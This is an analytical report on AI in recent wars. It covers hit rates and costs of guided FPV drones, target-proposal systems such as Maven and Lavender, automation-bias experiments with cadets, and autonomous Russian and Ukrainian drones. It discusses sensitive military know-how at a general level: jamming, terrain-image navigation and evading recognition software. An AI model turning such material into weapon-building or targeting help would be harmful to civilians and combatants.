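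These figures come from interviews, not a count of flights. Bondar writes that several people in different military organisations and companies agreed on the success rates. Their agreement is some evidence, but people in a small industry can repeat the same number to one another. Max Makarchuk of Brave1 had also predicted the 80 percent figure in 2024, before there was much to measure. The drop in drones per target is not separate evidence, because it is roughly what the two success rates imply.

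The comparison also depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS summarises the improvement as three- to fourfold, although going from 15 to 75 percent, the midpoints of the two ranges, would be a fivefold increase. According to the study, highly skilled pilots achieve 30 to 50 percent unaided, so for them 75 percent would be 1.5 to 2.5 times their unaided rate. Guidance helps novices far more than experts, and that difference may matter more than the average to an army that is losing pilots.

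The definition of success is also fairly loose. The drones usually hit within what operators called a "reasonable radius", meaning they would strike a tank or trench but not necessarily a weak point. A skilled pilot who flies a drone into an open hatch may destroy a tank that a software-guided drone would only damage.

Jajcay's records allow a rough check of the CSIS range. If guidance had saved every drone his team lost to enemy jamming, and all of them had then succeeded, the team's hit rate would have risen from 43 percent to 74 percent, which is within that range. Guidance might also have prevented some misses unrelated to jamming. But it could not have helped drones that lost their link before the pilot found the target, and some charges would still have failed. A team like his could therefore reach 75 percent, but only if nearly everything else went well.

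The Institute for the Study of War concluded in June 2025 that neither army had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and that both had turned to fibre-optic control when guidance software proved difficult. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing such drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". In his experience, it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target, had trouble following moving ones, and carried cameras that could not recognise a target at 500 metres. The head of another Ukrainian company had said in 2024 that guidance algorithms were weak, and that Russia was jamming along the front line instead of near the targets, so drones could lose contact soon after launch.

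CSIS found that Ukraine had begun buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*, Bondar said the true number of AI-enhanced drones might be much higher. She also estimated that the Ukrainian military wanted at least half of the drones it bought in 2025 to have AI guidance.

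Much of the disagreement about how well the drones worked could come from what each person was counting. CSIS does not say whether its success rate includes drones that never got close enough to lock on. If 60 percent of drones got that far and 75 percent of those hit, a manufacturer counting from lock-on would correctly report a 75 percent success rate, and a commander counting from take-off would correctly report 45 percent. The manufacturer who spoke to the Institute for the Study of War was mostly describing drones that failed before the guidance could help.

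Makers' claims fit this pattern, since a demonstration usually begins with the target in view. ZIR told CSIS that its software could hit vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h, and CSIS gives 80 km/h for VGI-9. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reported that The Fourth Law's module guided drones over the last 400 to 500 metres and that all of its first ten test launches hit. That result is encouraging but does not establish a hit rate near 100 percent, because a system that hit 75 percent of the time would still hit all ten targets in about one series in 18.

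Soldiers have given the makers' claims some support. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away, and said his team would have had "absolutely no way" of reaching it without guidance. His account shows that guidance can help at long range, but not how often it does.

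Opinions still differed in mid-2026. The military-affairs site Trench Art wrote that guidance had spread widely on FPV drones from 2025 and had largely solved the problem Jajcay described. But Molloy, whose study covers the period to June 2026, called such drones "immature and unreliable at scale". Guidance was certainly more common by then than when CSIS and the Institute for the Study of War were writing, but no published count of flights shows how often it succeeded in combat.

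### Drones per hit and cost per hit

If each drone hits with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of drones per hit is 1/*p*. That is 6.7 drones at 15 percent, the middle of the CSIS range for unguided drones, and 1.3 at 75 percent.

A commander who needs to destroy a particular target cannot plan on the average number of drones per hit. At a hit rate of 15 percent, that average is about seven, but seven drones will all miss about a third of the time. If the hit rate is *p*, the chance that *n* drones all miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A 90 percent chance of at least one hit therefore requires 15 drones at a hit rate of 15 percent, but only two at 75 percent.

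Adding $100 for a guidance module, the upper end of The Fourth Law's price range, to Jajcay's $500 gives an illustrative cost of $600 per guided sortie.

| Case | Hit rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, middle of the CSIS range | 15% | 6.7 | 15 | About $3,300 |
| Unguided, Jajcay's team | 43% | 2.3 | 5 | About $1,200 |
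| Guided, if only 60% get close enough to lock on | 45% | 2.2 | 4 | About $1,300 |
| Guided, middle of the CSIS range | 75% | 1.3 | 2 | $800 |

Because the guided drone costs 20 percent more, it saves money if it hits at least 20 percent more often. An inexperienced crew would have to raise its hit rate from 15 percent to 18, and a team as good as Jajcay's from 43 percent to about 52. On the table's more pessimistic assumption, the module would not pay for itself for the better team. Including the costs of training and losing pilots, which this calculation omits, would strengthen the case for guidance.

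Fibre-optic drones look worse by this measure. At roughly $1,000 a sortie, they would have to hit 86 percent of the time to match the cost per hit of Jajcay's radio-controlled drones. Armies bought them anyway because radio-controlled drones could not hit anything on days when jammers were on, which an average does not show.

Those days also undermine the assumption that each flight is independent. Suppose a jammer covers the target half the time. No radio-controlled drone gets through while it is on, and 30 percent hit while it is off. The average is still 15 percent, and over a long campaign the army will still use about 6.7 drones per hit if it sends the same number whether or not the jammer is on. But a commander who sends 15 drones at one target on one afternoon has just under a 50 percent chance of a hit, rather than the 91 percent expected if flights were independent, because if the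 jammer is on, all 15 will fail, and so would another 50.

Crews can sometimes exploit this shared dependence. One of Molloy's interviewees described sending a single drone to find and destroy the jamming station before the rest of the FPV drones followed. If the first drone succeeds, all the others have a better chance.

Guided drones that lock on from outside a jammer's range avoid this cause of failure, but they share others. Fog over a target will spoil both attacks, so two drones that each have a 75 percent hit rate may have much less than the 94 percent combined chance of a hit calculated by treating the attacks as independent. Drones that also rely on automatic recognition may all run the same program. If one copy mistakes a decoy for a tank, another copy given a similar image will probably make the same error, whereas a second human pilot might notice the first pilot's mistake.

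## Software that proposes targets and the people who approve them, 2023–2026

Terminal guidance starts after a person has chosen the target, but armies also use decision-support systems earlier in the kill chain to propose targets for a person to approve. How well that approval works as a check depends on what information the person can see, how long they have to decide and whether they can reject the target.

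### From sensor data to an order

Marina Miron, who studies military AI at King's College London, described the basic sequence in *‘Attacks will be fully autonomous’* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by the Dominican Republic Post. A drone detects something, software places it on a live battlefield map, and the system notifies the nearest artillery unit.

In a more elaborate case, recognition software might label a shape in a drone's video as a probable howitzer and give it a score. An intercepted radio transmission comes from about the same place, and a satellite picture from the day before shows fresh tracks. Because the positions and times are close, the system merges the three into one entry and checks it against databases of known sites and friendly troops. The commander sees a symbol on a map and a list of units that could hit the target. If the commander approves, the coordinates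 go to a gun crew or a drone pilot.

The symbol is much simpler than the evidence behind it. The software may have merged signs of two different vehicles, and a ten-year-old database entry can look as reliable as one added the same day. A commander who doesn't open the evidence will not notice either problem.

Ukraine's Delta and Russia's Svod both work broadly in this way. The system described in most detail is the American Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference that in Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a single picture, identified the unit best placed to strike, and suggested the direction of attack and the munitions. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reported his speech.

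| System | Fairly well documented | Rests mainly on official statements |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | Ukrainian forces use it to pool and search data from the battlefield | A person decides on each strike |
| Svod | Russia has been issuing it to front-line units since trials in late 2025 | It offers options, and a commander chooses |
| Maven | American forces used it to find targets in Iraq and Syria in 2024 and in Iran in 2026 | It cuts hours of work to seconds, and people always make the final decision |

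Miron said it was impossible to find out how far the Ukrainian and Russian claims about human decisions are true.

The claims about speed have some support. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research on the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven and 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000. According to the Air Force Times, Pentagon data from 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 percent. The software may well have improved since then, but the Pentagon was already using it to pick targets in 2024.

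### Lavender

The most detailed account of how soldiers approved such proposals comes from the war in Gaza. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call, described a system that marked people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting, as Common Dreams noted. A second system, the Gospel, marked buildings. A third, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to their family, according to The Conversation.

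Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. It proposed people as targets, officers approved them, and the air force bombed them.

The officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. The army had checked a sample of its results by hand and found errors in about 10 percent of cases, some involving people with little or no connection to a militant group. It then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one officer described the people approving targets as a "rubber stamp" and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

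At that pace, one person working eight hours a day could get through all 37,000 names in 26 days. If the 10 percent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of those names were there by mistake. Checking for a man's voice might reveal that a militant had given his phone to his wife, but not that he had given it to his brother. Being on the list did not mean a person would be attacked, and nobody has published a count of the people killed because of Lavender's mistakes.

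A strike on a correctly identified man could still kill his family, because the army often attacked these men at home. The officers said that in the early weeks commanders allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant. More accurate software would not have changed that limit, because commanders set it.

The Israeli military denied the central claims, telling The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people who could be attacked, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

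Later evidence has not settled the dispute. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. But they make the point in a footnote and add no evidence of their own. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name may also have been free to take longer, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, commanders decided how much doubt was tolerable. Six anonymous officers cannot establish what was normal across an army, but they described their own work in specific terms. Without records of how long reviews took, the military's general denial is weak evidence against them.

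### Maven in Syria, Somalia and Iran

In February 2024 the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official said that Maven had helped to identify them. According to Airwars, which records civilian harm, this was the first such public statement about particular American strikes. But American forces had been using Maven for years. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying farm workers home from an olive press. Two died, and a third, known as Barakat, lost an arm.

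Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but this did not show whether the people in it were a threat. The commander had little time to decide that with a raid under way 300 metres away. The U.S. military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The remaining 19 deaths could reflect Maven, but President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before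 it arrived. The figures therefore cannot show that Maven caused more deaths, but they also don't support the claim that it reduced them.

The United States used Maven on a much larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Strikes on the first day hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed there, 120 of them children, and other counts range up to 175.

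The Minab school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found that it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and satellite pictures showed three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. But the Defense Intelligence Agency coding that reached the command running the war still labelled it a military target. An American analyst had flagged the changes in 2019, but the note never reached the people who needed it because their systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. Sources told CNN that the targeting platform displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

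Accounts differ about how far AI was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributed the mistake to human reviewers with outdated information. According to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found too much reliance on AI, as well as old intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

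These accounts could all be true. If Maven recommended the building because of an old label, and a reviewer approved it because of the same label, the reviewer's approval added no protection. Much the same was true of the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The law professor Rebecca Crootof places Minab in a series of American targeting errors that includes the 2021 Kabul strike, and blames the institution (Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*). The comparison is fair, but the software may still have contributed, because a faster process can put more old entries in front of reviewers who have less time to question them.

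Palantir had built Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, into Maven. Claude's role is also disputed. The Decoder wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that it did not draw up target lists. The Pentagon could resolve much of this, but it had not released its findings by late November.

### Experiments on automation bias

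Evidence from wars shows that people approved bad proposals, but it doesn't show how often they would have made the same mistake without the software. Experiments can test this by giving people advice that the researchers know to be wrong.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they had ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received a recommendation that was sometimes wrong, and could then change their answer. The researchers presented the recommendation as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested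 or still in testing.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could worsen automation bias.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds, in which a participant could check the advice against the picture.

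| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging a reviewer because it excludes the rounds in which the AI was right. Cadets given wrong advice accepted it about one time in 12, even with the evidence on the screen. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, whereas the civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

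Kahn and colleagues suggest military education as a possible cause, but they could not test that. The civilians' practice scores were little better than chance, so many of them may not have mastered the task, though adjusting for those scores did not remove the difference between the groups. The civilians had also taken the survey three years before the other group, when chatbots were not yet common.

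Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which Kahn and colleagues treat as a sign of aversion to algorithms. That figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It covers 516 rounds, close to the total of about 524 expected to include AI advice, given 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and advice in four rounds out of nine. A correct cadet who kept the same answer when the AI agreed would then have counted as rejecting its advice.

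Resisting the software's recommendation was also easier in the experiment than it would be in a command post. The cadets formed their own opinion before they saw the recommendation, whereas a targeting officer often sees the software's proposal first, and none of the cadets were tired, outranked or under fire. The design could not test errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a danger because the software gave no warning.

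### Time, evidence and the power to refuse

Time for review is the easiest of these conditions to measure. If 20 people each worked a 12-hour shift, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. That might be enough to compare two satellite images, but probably not to obtain a new one. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that the time available to review targets was "exceedingly small".

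Commanders have much less reason to hurry a strike on a building than one on a missile launcher that is about to drive away. The Minab school had stood in the same place for years, and waiting a day for a new photograph would have had little downside. An army could therefore set a short minimum review time for moving targets and a much longer one for fixed sites.

An army that measures its success by the speed of its strikes will tend to see careful review of targets as a delay. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, said that Ukraine keeps a person in the loop, but that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down (AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026), a reprinted Reuters interview).

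More time helps only if reviewers have evidence independent of the software's data. Suppose 100 of the software's 1,000 proposals are wrong. If reviewers had separate evidence on each proposal and accepted wrong ones at the cadets' rate, they would approve about eight of the 100. If they saw only the data behind the software's errors, they might approve all 100, however long they looked. Independent evidence could be a new picture, data from a different sensor or the judgment of an analyst who has not seen the software's conclusion. Reviewers could also record their own judgment before seeing the proposal, as the cadets did.

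A reviewer also has to be able to refuse. At a minimum, a target without approval should stay off the strike list, and asking for more evidence should not count against the person who asks. Commanders could test whether reviewers reject bad targets by adding known false ones to the queue, much as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans. Approving the planted targets would show that the review was failing, but a low refusal rate alone would not, because the proposals might be good. These conditions cover much of what campaigners meant by meaningful human control, and an outside inspector could check them.

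Software could plausibly protect civilians better than people do alone. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody checked. AI that only copies existing work can repeat that error faster. But AI could also search for signs of civilians, though Lewis said militaries rarely ask for such tools. Palantir now promotes its software partly as a way to protect civilians, according to Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), but it has a commercial interest in doing so.

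At Minab, such a tool could have compared old and new satellite pictures and flagged the entrances and the sports field, or searched old files and found the analyst's note. Even a warning from software that recognises only 60 percent of schools would be a good reason to pause an attack, because a false alarm only causes a delay and a correct one may save a hundred children. The same software would be a poor basis for launching an attack.

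Reviewers may wrongly treat the absence of an alarm as proof that a site is clear. In this example the software would miss 40 percent of schools, and a reviewer who had stopped checking for them would miss them too. The Minab platform's warnings would also have been more useful if reviewers had been required to answer them before they could approve the target.

Armies can learn whether such tools reduce harm only by investigating what their strikes hit. Lewis thinks this check matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. In July, more than four months after the Minab strike, American commanders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind it, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026).

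## Drones that find and strike targets without an operator, 2025–2026

A person can approve or reject a drone's target only while connected to the drone, and jamming at the front often cuts that connection. Engineers in Ukraine and Russia therefore worked on drones that could find and attack a target alone. After more than a dozen interviews with AI developers, drone makers, military insiders and specialists on Russia, Euromaidan Press concluded in April 2026 that no complete weapon of this kind existed yet. Visual navigation, automatic target recognition and terminal guidance existed as separate functions, but Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War said automatic decision-making was still missing.

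Combining these functions is harder than building each one. The drone has to interpret its video, track its position, choose a target and steer towards it, all on a computer small enough to carry. A larger recognition model needs more computing power, which adds weight and drains the battery, so the drone carries less explosive or flies a shorter distance.

People disagreed about whether such weapons existed partly because they disagreed about how well a weapon had to work to count. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard with the call sign Walrus told Euromaidan Press that both armies already had the capability but seldom used it, and that he expected wider use within 18 months. The programmer Jack thought such systems were still extremely hard to make reliable at scale. But even an unreliable weapon can kill people, and an army at war may use one to find out how well it works.

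### The V2U and a test near Bakhmut

CSIS had already made a stronger claim than the developers. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, written about four years into the full-scale war, it judged that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. This was a marked change from an earlier GZERO Media interview, *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, in which CSIS's Kateryna Bondar called full autonomy "really far" from the front.

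Ukrainian specialists examined intercepted Russian V2U drones and found none of the parts that would let an operator control them, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. In combat, V2Us flew through jammed areas, appeared to select targets independently, and used visual markings to coordinate in groups. According to CSIS, Russia kept refining the drone even though it had caused civilian casualties.

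Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence ministry, said Russian forces used V2Us to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. Gwara Media (2026) quoted him as saying that such a drone does not need a specific target and that its operators could send it in a certain direction to look for the first warehouse.

"Likely" is a reasonable word for this evidence. The missing radio parts show that nobody was steering the drone at the end, but from the ground, a drone that found its own target could look much the same as one sent to attack a building its operators had chosen beforehand. Investigators need the instructions stored on board to tell the two apart.

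In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported an account by a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry of a test two years earlier. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's later article, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), placed the test near the town of Chasiv Yar and reported that the drones' autonomous setting was called "Terminator mode".

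This account is more specific than the UN's two sentences about the Kargu-2 in Libya, since it gives a place, an approximate date, the number of drones and the number of dead. But it comes from a drone manufacturer, which may benefit from the publicity, and nobody has independently confirmed it. If it is true, drones of this kind killed people two years before the better-documented deaths in Zaporizhzhia. The drones' instructions limited the area but hardly limited the type of target, so an ambulance or a soldier trying to surrender would have qualified.

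### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

The Molniya ("lightning") is a cheap Russian drone that looks like a model aeroplane. A pilot normally steers it through video goggles, much like an FPV drone. Militarnyi's *Lightning 13* puts its cost at up to $1,600 and dates its first use in combat to November 2024, when one hit a high-rise building in Kharkiv. According to StateWatch's *“Molniya” with AI* (2025), the "artificial intelligence" in some Molniyas in October 2025 was only a video tracker, which follows what a pilot has already marked.

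By the summer of 2026, Ukraine was recovering a different version of the Molniya. Beskrestnov examined one that Ukrainian forces had brought down over the southern city of Zaporizhzhia. It had a camera and a computer but no control antenna, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). A separate circuit was meant to blow the drone up if anyone opened its cover.

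On 6 July, a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The New York Times published its investigation of the strike on 24 August; the syndicated text is Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Before launch, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that station, using stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course. Its software was to pick the exact target once it was close, most likely the station's propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall first.

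Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, was running away when the drone exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the other two people killed as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

A Ukrainian forensic team examined the wreckage, and Ukrainian officers and drone experts interpreted the findings, so most of the evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials also showed reporters the remains of two other drones that had not exploded. The reporters photographed the computer inside each, and Nvidia, the American manufacturer, confirmed from the photographs that both were Jetson Orins. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) notes that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

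Officials said the computer was not encrypted, so they could see the stored terrain pictures and the kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise and attack. Kramer and Meduza understood that this computer came from the attack, but The Insider mentions only computers from other drones. The evidence is therefore stronger for this type of drone than for the one that exploded at the petrol station.

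| Finding | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | No pilot was steering or could call off the attack | Whether operators had already fixed the exact target |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | The drone could analyse its video on board | Which functions it was running, since navigation and terminal guidance also need a computer |
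| A programmed route to one petrol station | A person chose the place | Whether the drone would have attacked a similar tank elsewhere |
| Software for recognising propane tanks | The drone could pick out a tank by itself | Whether it had picked one before it hit the wall |

Bondar called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The missing antenna is arguably better proof, because a piloted drone with terminal guidance may also carry such a computer but still needs a link to its operator. The computer and the missing antenna are most persuasive when considered together with the recognition software.

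Nvidia said it made the Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars, for students, developers and start-ups. The company said it did not sell the device in Russia, but that resellers made it widely available. Ukrainian military intelligence also found one in a new Russian cruise missile, and its markings showed it was made in March 2025, long after Western governments had restricted such exports. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reported any Russian response to the findings about the strike.

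No operator was involved after launch, but whether the Molniya was an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as its target. If the target was a propane tank, the drone fits the ICRC's definition, because the software was to select the tank by matching a shape to a profile. If the target was the petrol station, a person had selected it and the software was only choosing where to hit. The American directive might treat that as semi-autonomous, as it does when software picks one tank from a military column that an operator has chosen. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the drone as a "preprogrammed tool", which fits the evidence better than the idea of a machine searching the city for people to attack.

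Bondar considered this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. CSIS had earlier mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but casualties can include the wounded. In *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, Ruberry (2026) wrote, slightly more broadly, that experts believed these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, although mines, which nobody controls after laying them, would be an exception.

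Local air-defence officers said that Russia had been testing these drones on pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as on military recruitment centres, so the software does not seem to have mistaken a civilian object for a military one. According to Meduza, Ukraine dates the tests in Zaporizhzhia to May. Nobody has established why Russia chose petrol stations, although a fixed object with a distinctive shape would make an easy test. With better steering, the drone would have passed the wall and hit the tanks, which might have killed more people.

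Kramer also reported an argument that armies should be required to put AI in their weapons because a guided weapon, unlike an artillery shell, can check what is in front of it. This would protect civilians only if the software also had instructions to turn away from, for example, a person running across a forecourt, but the categories that Ukrainian officials described to Kramer were things to attack.

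In an interview the day after the strike, Beskrestnov traced the method from the Lancet to the V2U and then to the Molniya, and said it was only a matter of time before Russia added it to the Shahed, the long-range drone it launches at Ukrainian cities (summarised in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026)). Unlike the short-range Molniya, a Shahed that searched for its own targets could do so over most of Ukraine.

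### The Hornet and who chose its targets

Ukraine has also tested drones that select their own targets. Mykhailo Fedorov, its recently dismissed defence minister, said one with no radio connection to a pilot had taken part in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those strikes.

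The Hornet, a much more common drone, is harder to classify. It is a small fixed-wing aircraft made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Ukrainian units have had it since spring 2025. In early 2026, the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard began using a modified version to attack lorries, fuel tankers and other supply vehicles far behind the front. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an Azov officer explained that each strike there destroys far more because supplies are still in lorries and trains, whereas close to the front they travel in cars or on soldiers' backs. The officer added that Russia cannot protect every road.

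A defence source told Janes, a military-information company, on 2 September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in three months and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting (Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). These claims rest on one unnamed source, but the scale, about 110 Hornets a day, is plausible. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, put Ukraine's production of all drones in this range class at tens of thousands a year.

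The phrase "AI guidance and targeting" leaves unclear who chose the targets. The software may have searched for a lorry and attacked it, or drawn a box around one before a person approved the strike. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's statement that AI helps such drones "identify targets during the final phase of flight", which is just as ambiguous.

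According to the Azov officer, who gave the clearest account, commanders divide the roads among units, intelligence officers say which types of vehicle and cargo matter most, and crews send the drones out in "hunting mode". The software can recognise a target and attack it without an operator. But the officer said a person "usually" made the final decision, then said that under corps policy it should be "made exclusively by the operator".

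Other descriptions agree with this. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), which drew on Russian studies of wreckage and on press reports, says the operator sees on-screen prompts showing what types of object the software has found and chooses which one to attack. United24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, also described an operator approving targets that the software had highlighted. Neither source could observe every attack. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* reports that the company would not discuss the drone's piloting system and that the Ukrainian army did not answer questions about it.

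The public evidence therefore indicates that the Hornet could attack without approval and that at least one large unit had a policy of requiring approval, but it does not establish that a person chose each of the 10,000 or so targets. The policy is hardest to follow when a Hornet loses contact before the operator has approved a target, because it must then either give up the attack or attack without approval. The officer did not explain which it would do.

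Shumlianskyi mentioned cases in which a Hornet switched from its original target to infantry, and thought this might mean the software's list of priority targets included the mobile teams that shoot at drones. But an operator with a working link could also have made the switch. Only the drone's or the crew's records could show which happened.

Russian statements do not settle the question either. In July, the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that Hornets left the choice of target entirely to program code and could hit a bus full of children, as Feshchuk reported in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (2026) for Russian state media. In October, he said the Hornet used preset algorithms for navigation and recognition instead of "smart AI", according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since a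 preset algorithm can also select a target. But Kuzyakin, who leads a Russian drone design centre, offered no evidence about any particular attack. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones flew autonomously along programmed routes, but this does not show how they selected targets.

In Ukraine, the pressure to remove the operator is more likely to come from jamming or a shortage of crews than from the number of strikes. A few dozen people could review 110 targets a day with plenty of time for each, which the American officers who used Maven in Iran did not have. The Azov officer said the software already allowed one team to launch several drones at once.

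Russian troops have responded by hanging nets over roads far behind the front, posting men with shotguns every 50 metres on important stretches, and painting lorries with zebra stripes or leaf patterns. The paint only makes sense as a defence against recognition software, because a person watching the video would still see a lorry. But it could work even when a human makes the final decision, if the operator relies on the software to point out targets.

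### Interceptors

Euromaidan Press reported that both armies also use interceptor drones that can lock on to an enemy drone and pursue it. In most of these, a person picks the target and the software then guides the interceptor to it, as terminal guidance does in an FPV drone.

An interceptor's software has less time to react than the software of a drone attacking a lorry. Two drones heading towards each other, each flying at 150 km/h, close the gap at about 83 metres a second. If the computer takes a tenth of a second to process a picture, the target is about eight metres closer by the time the interceptor responds. A person watching delayed video over a radio link has even less time to react, so interceptors are among the drones that gain most from automation.

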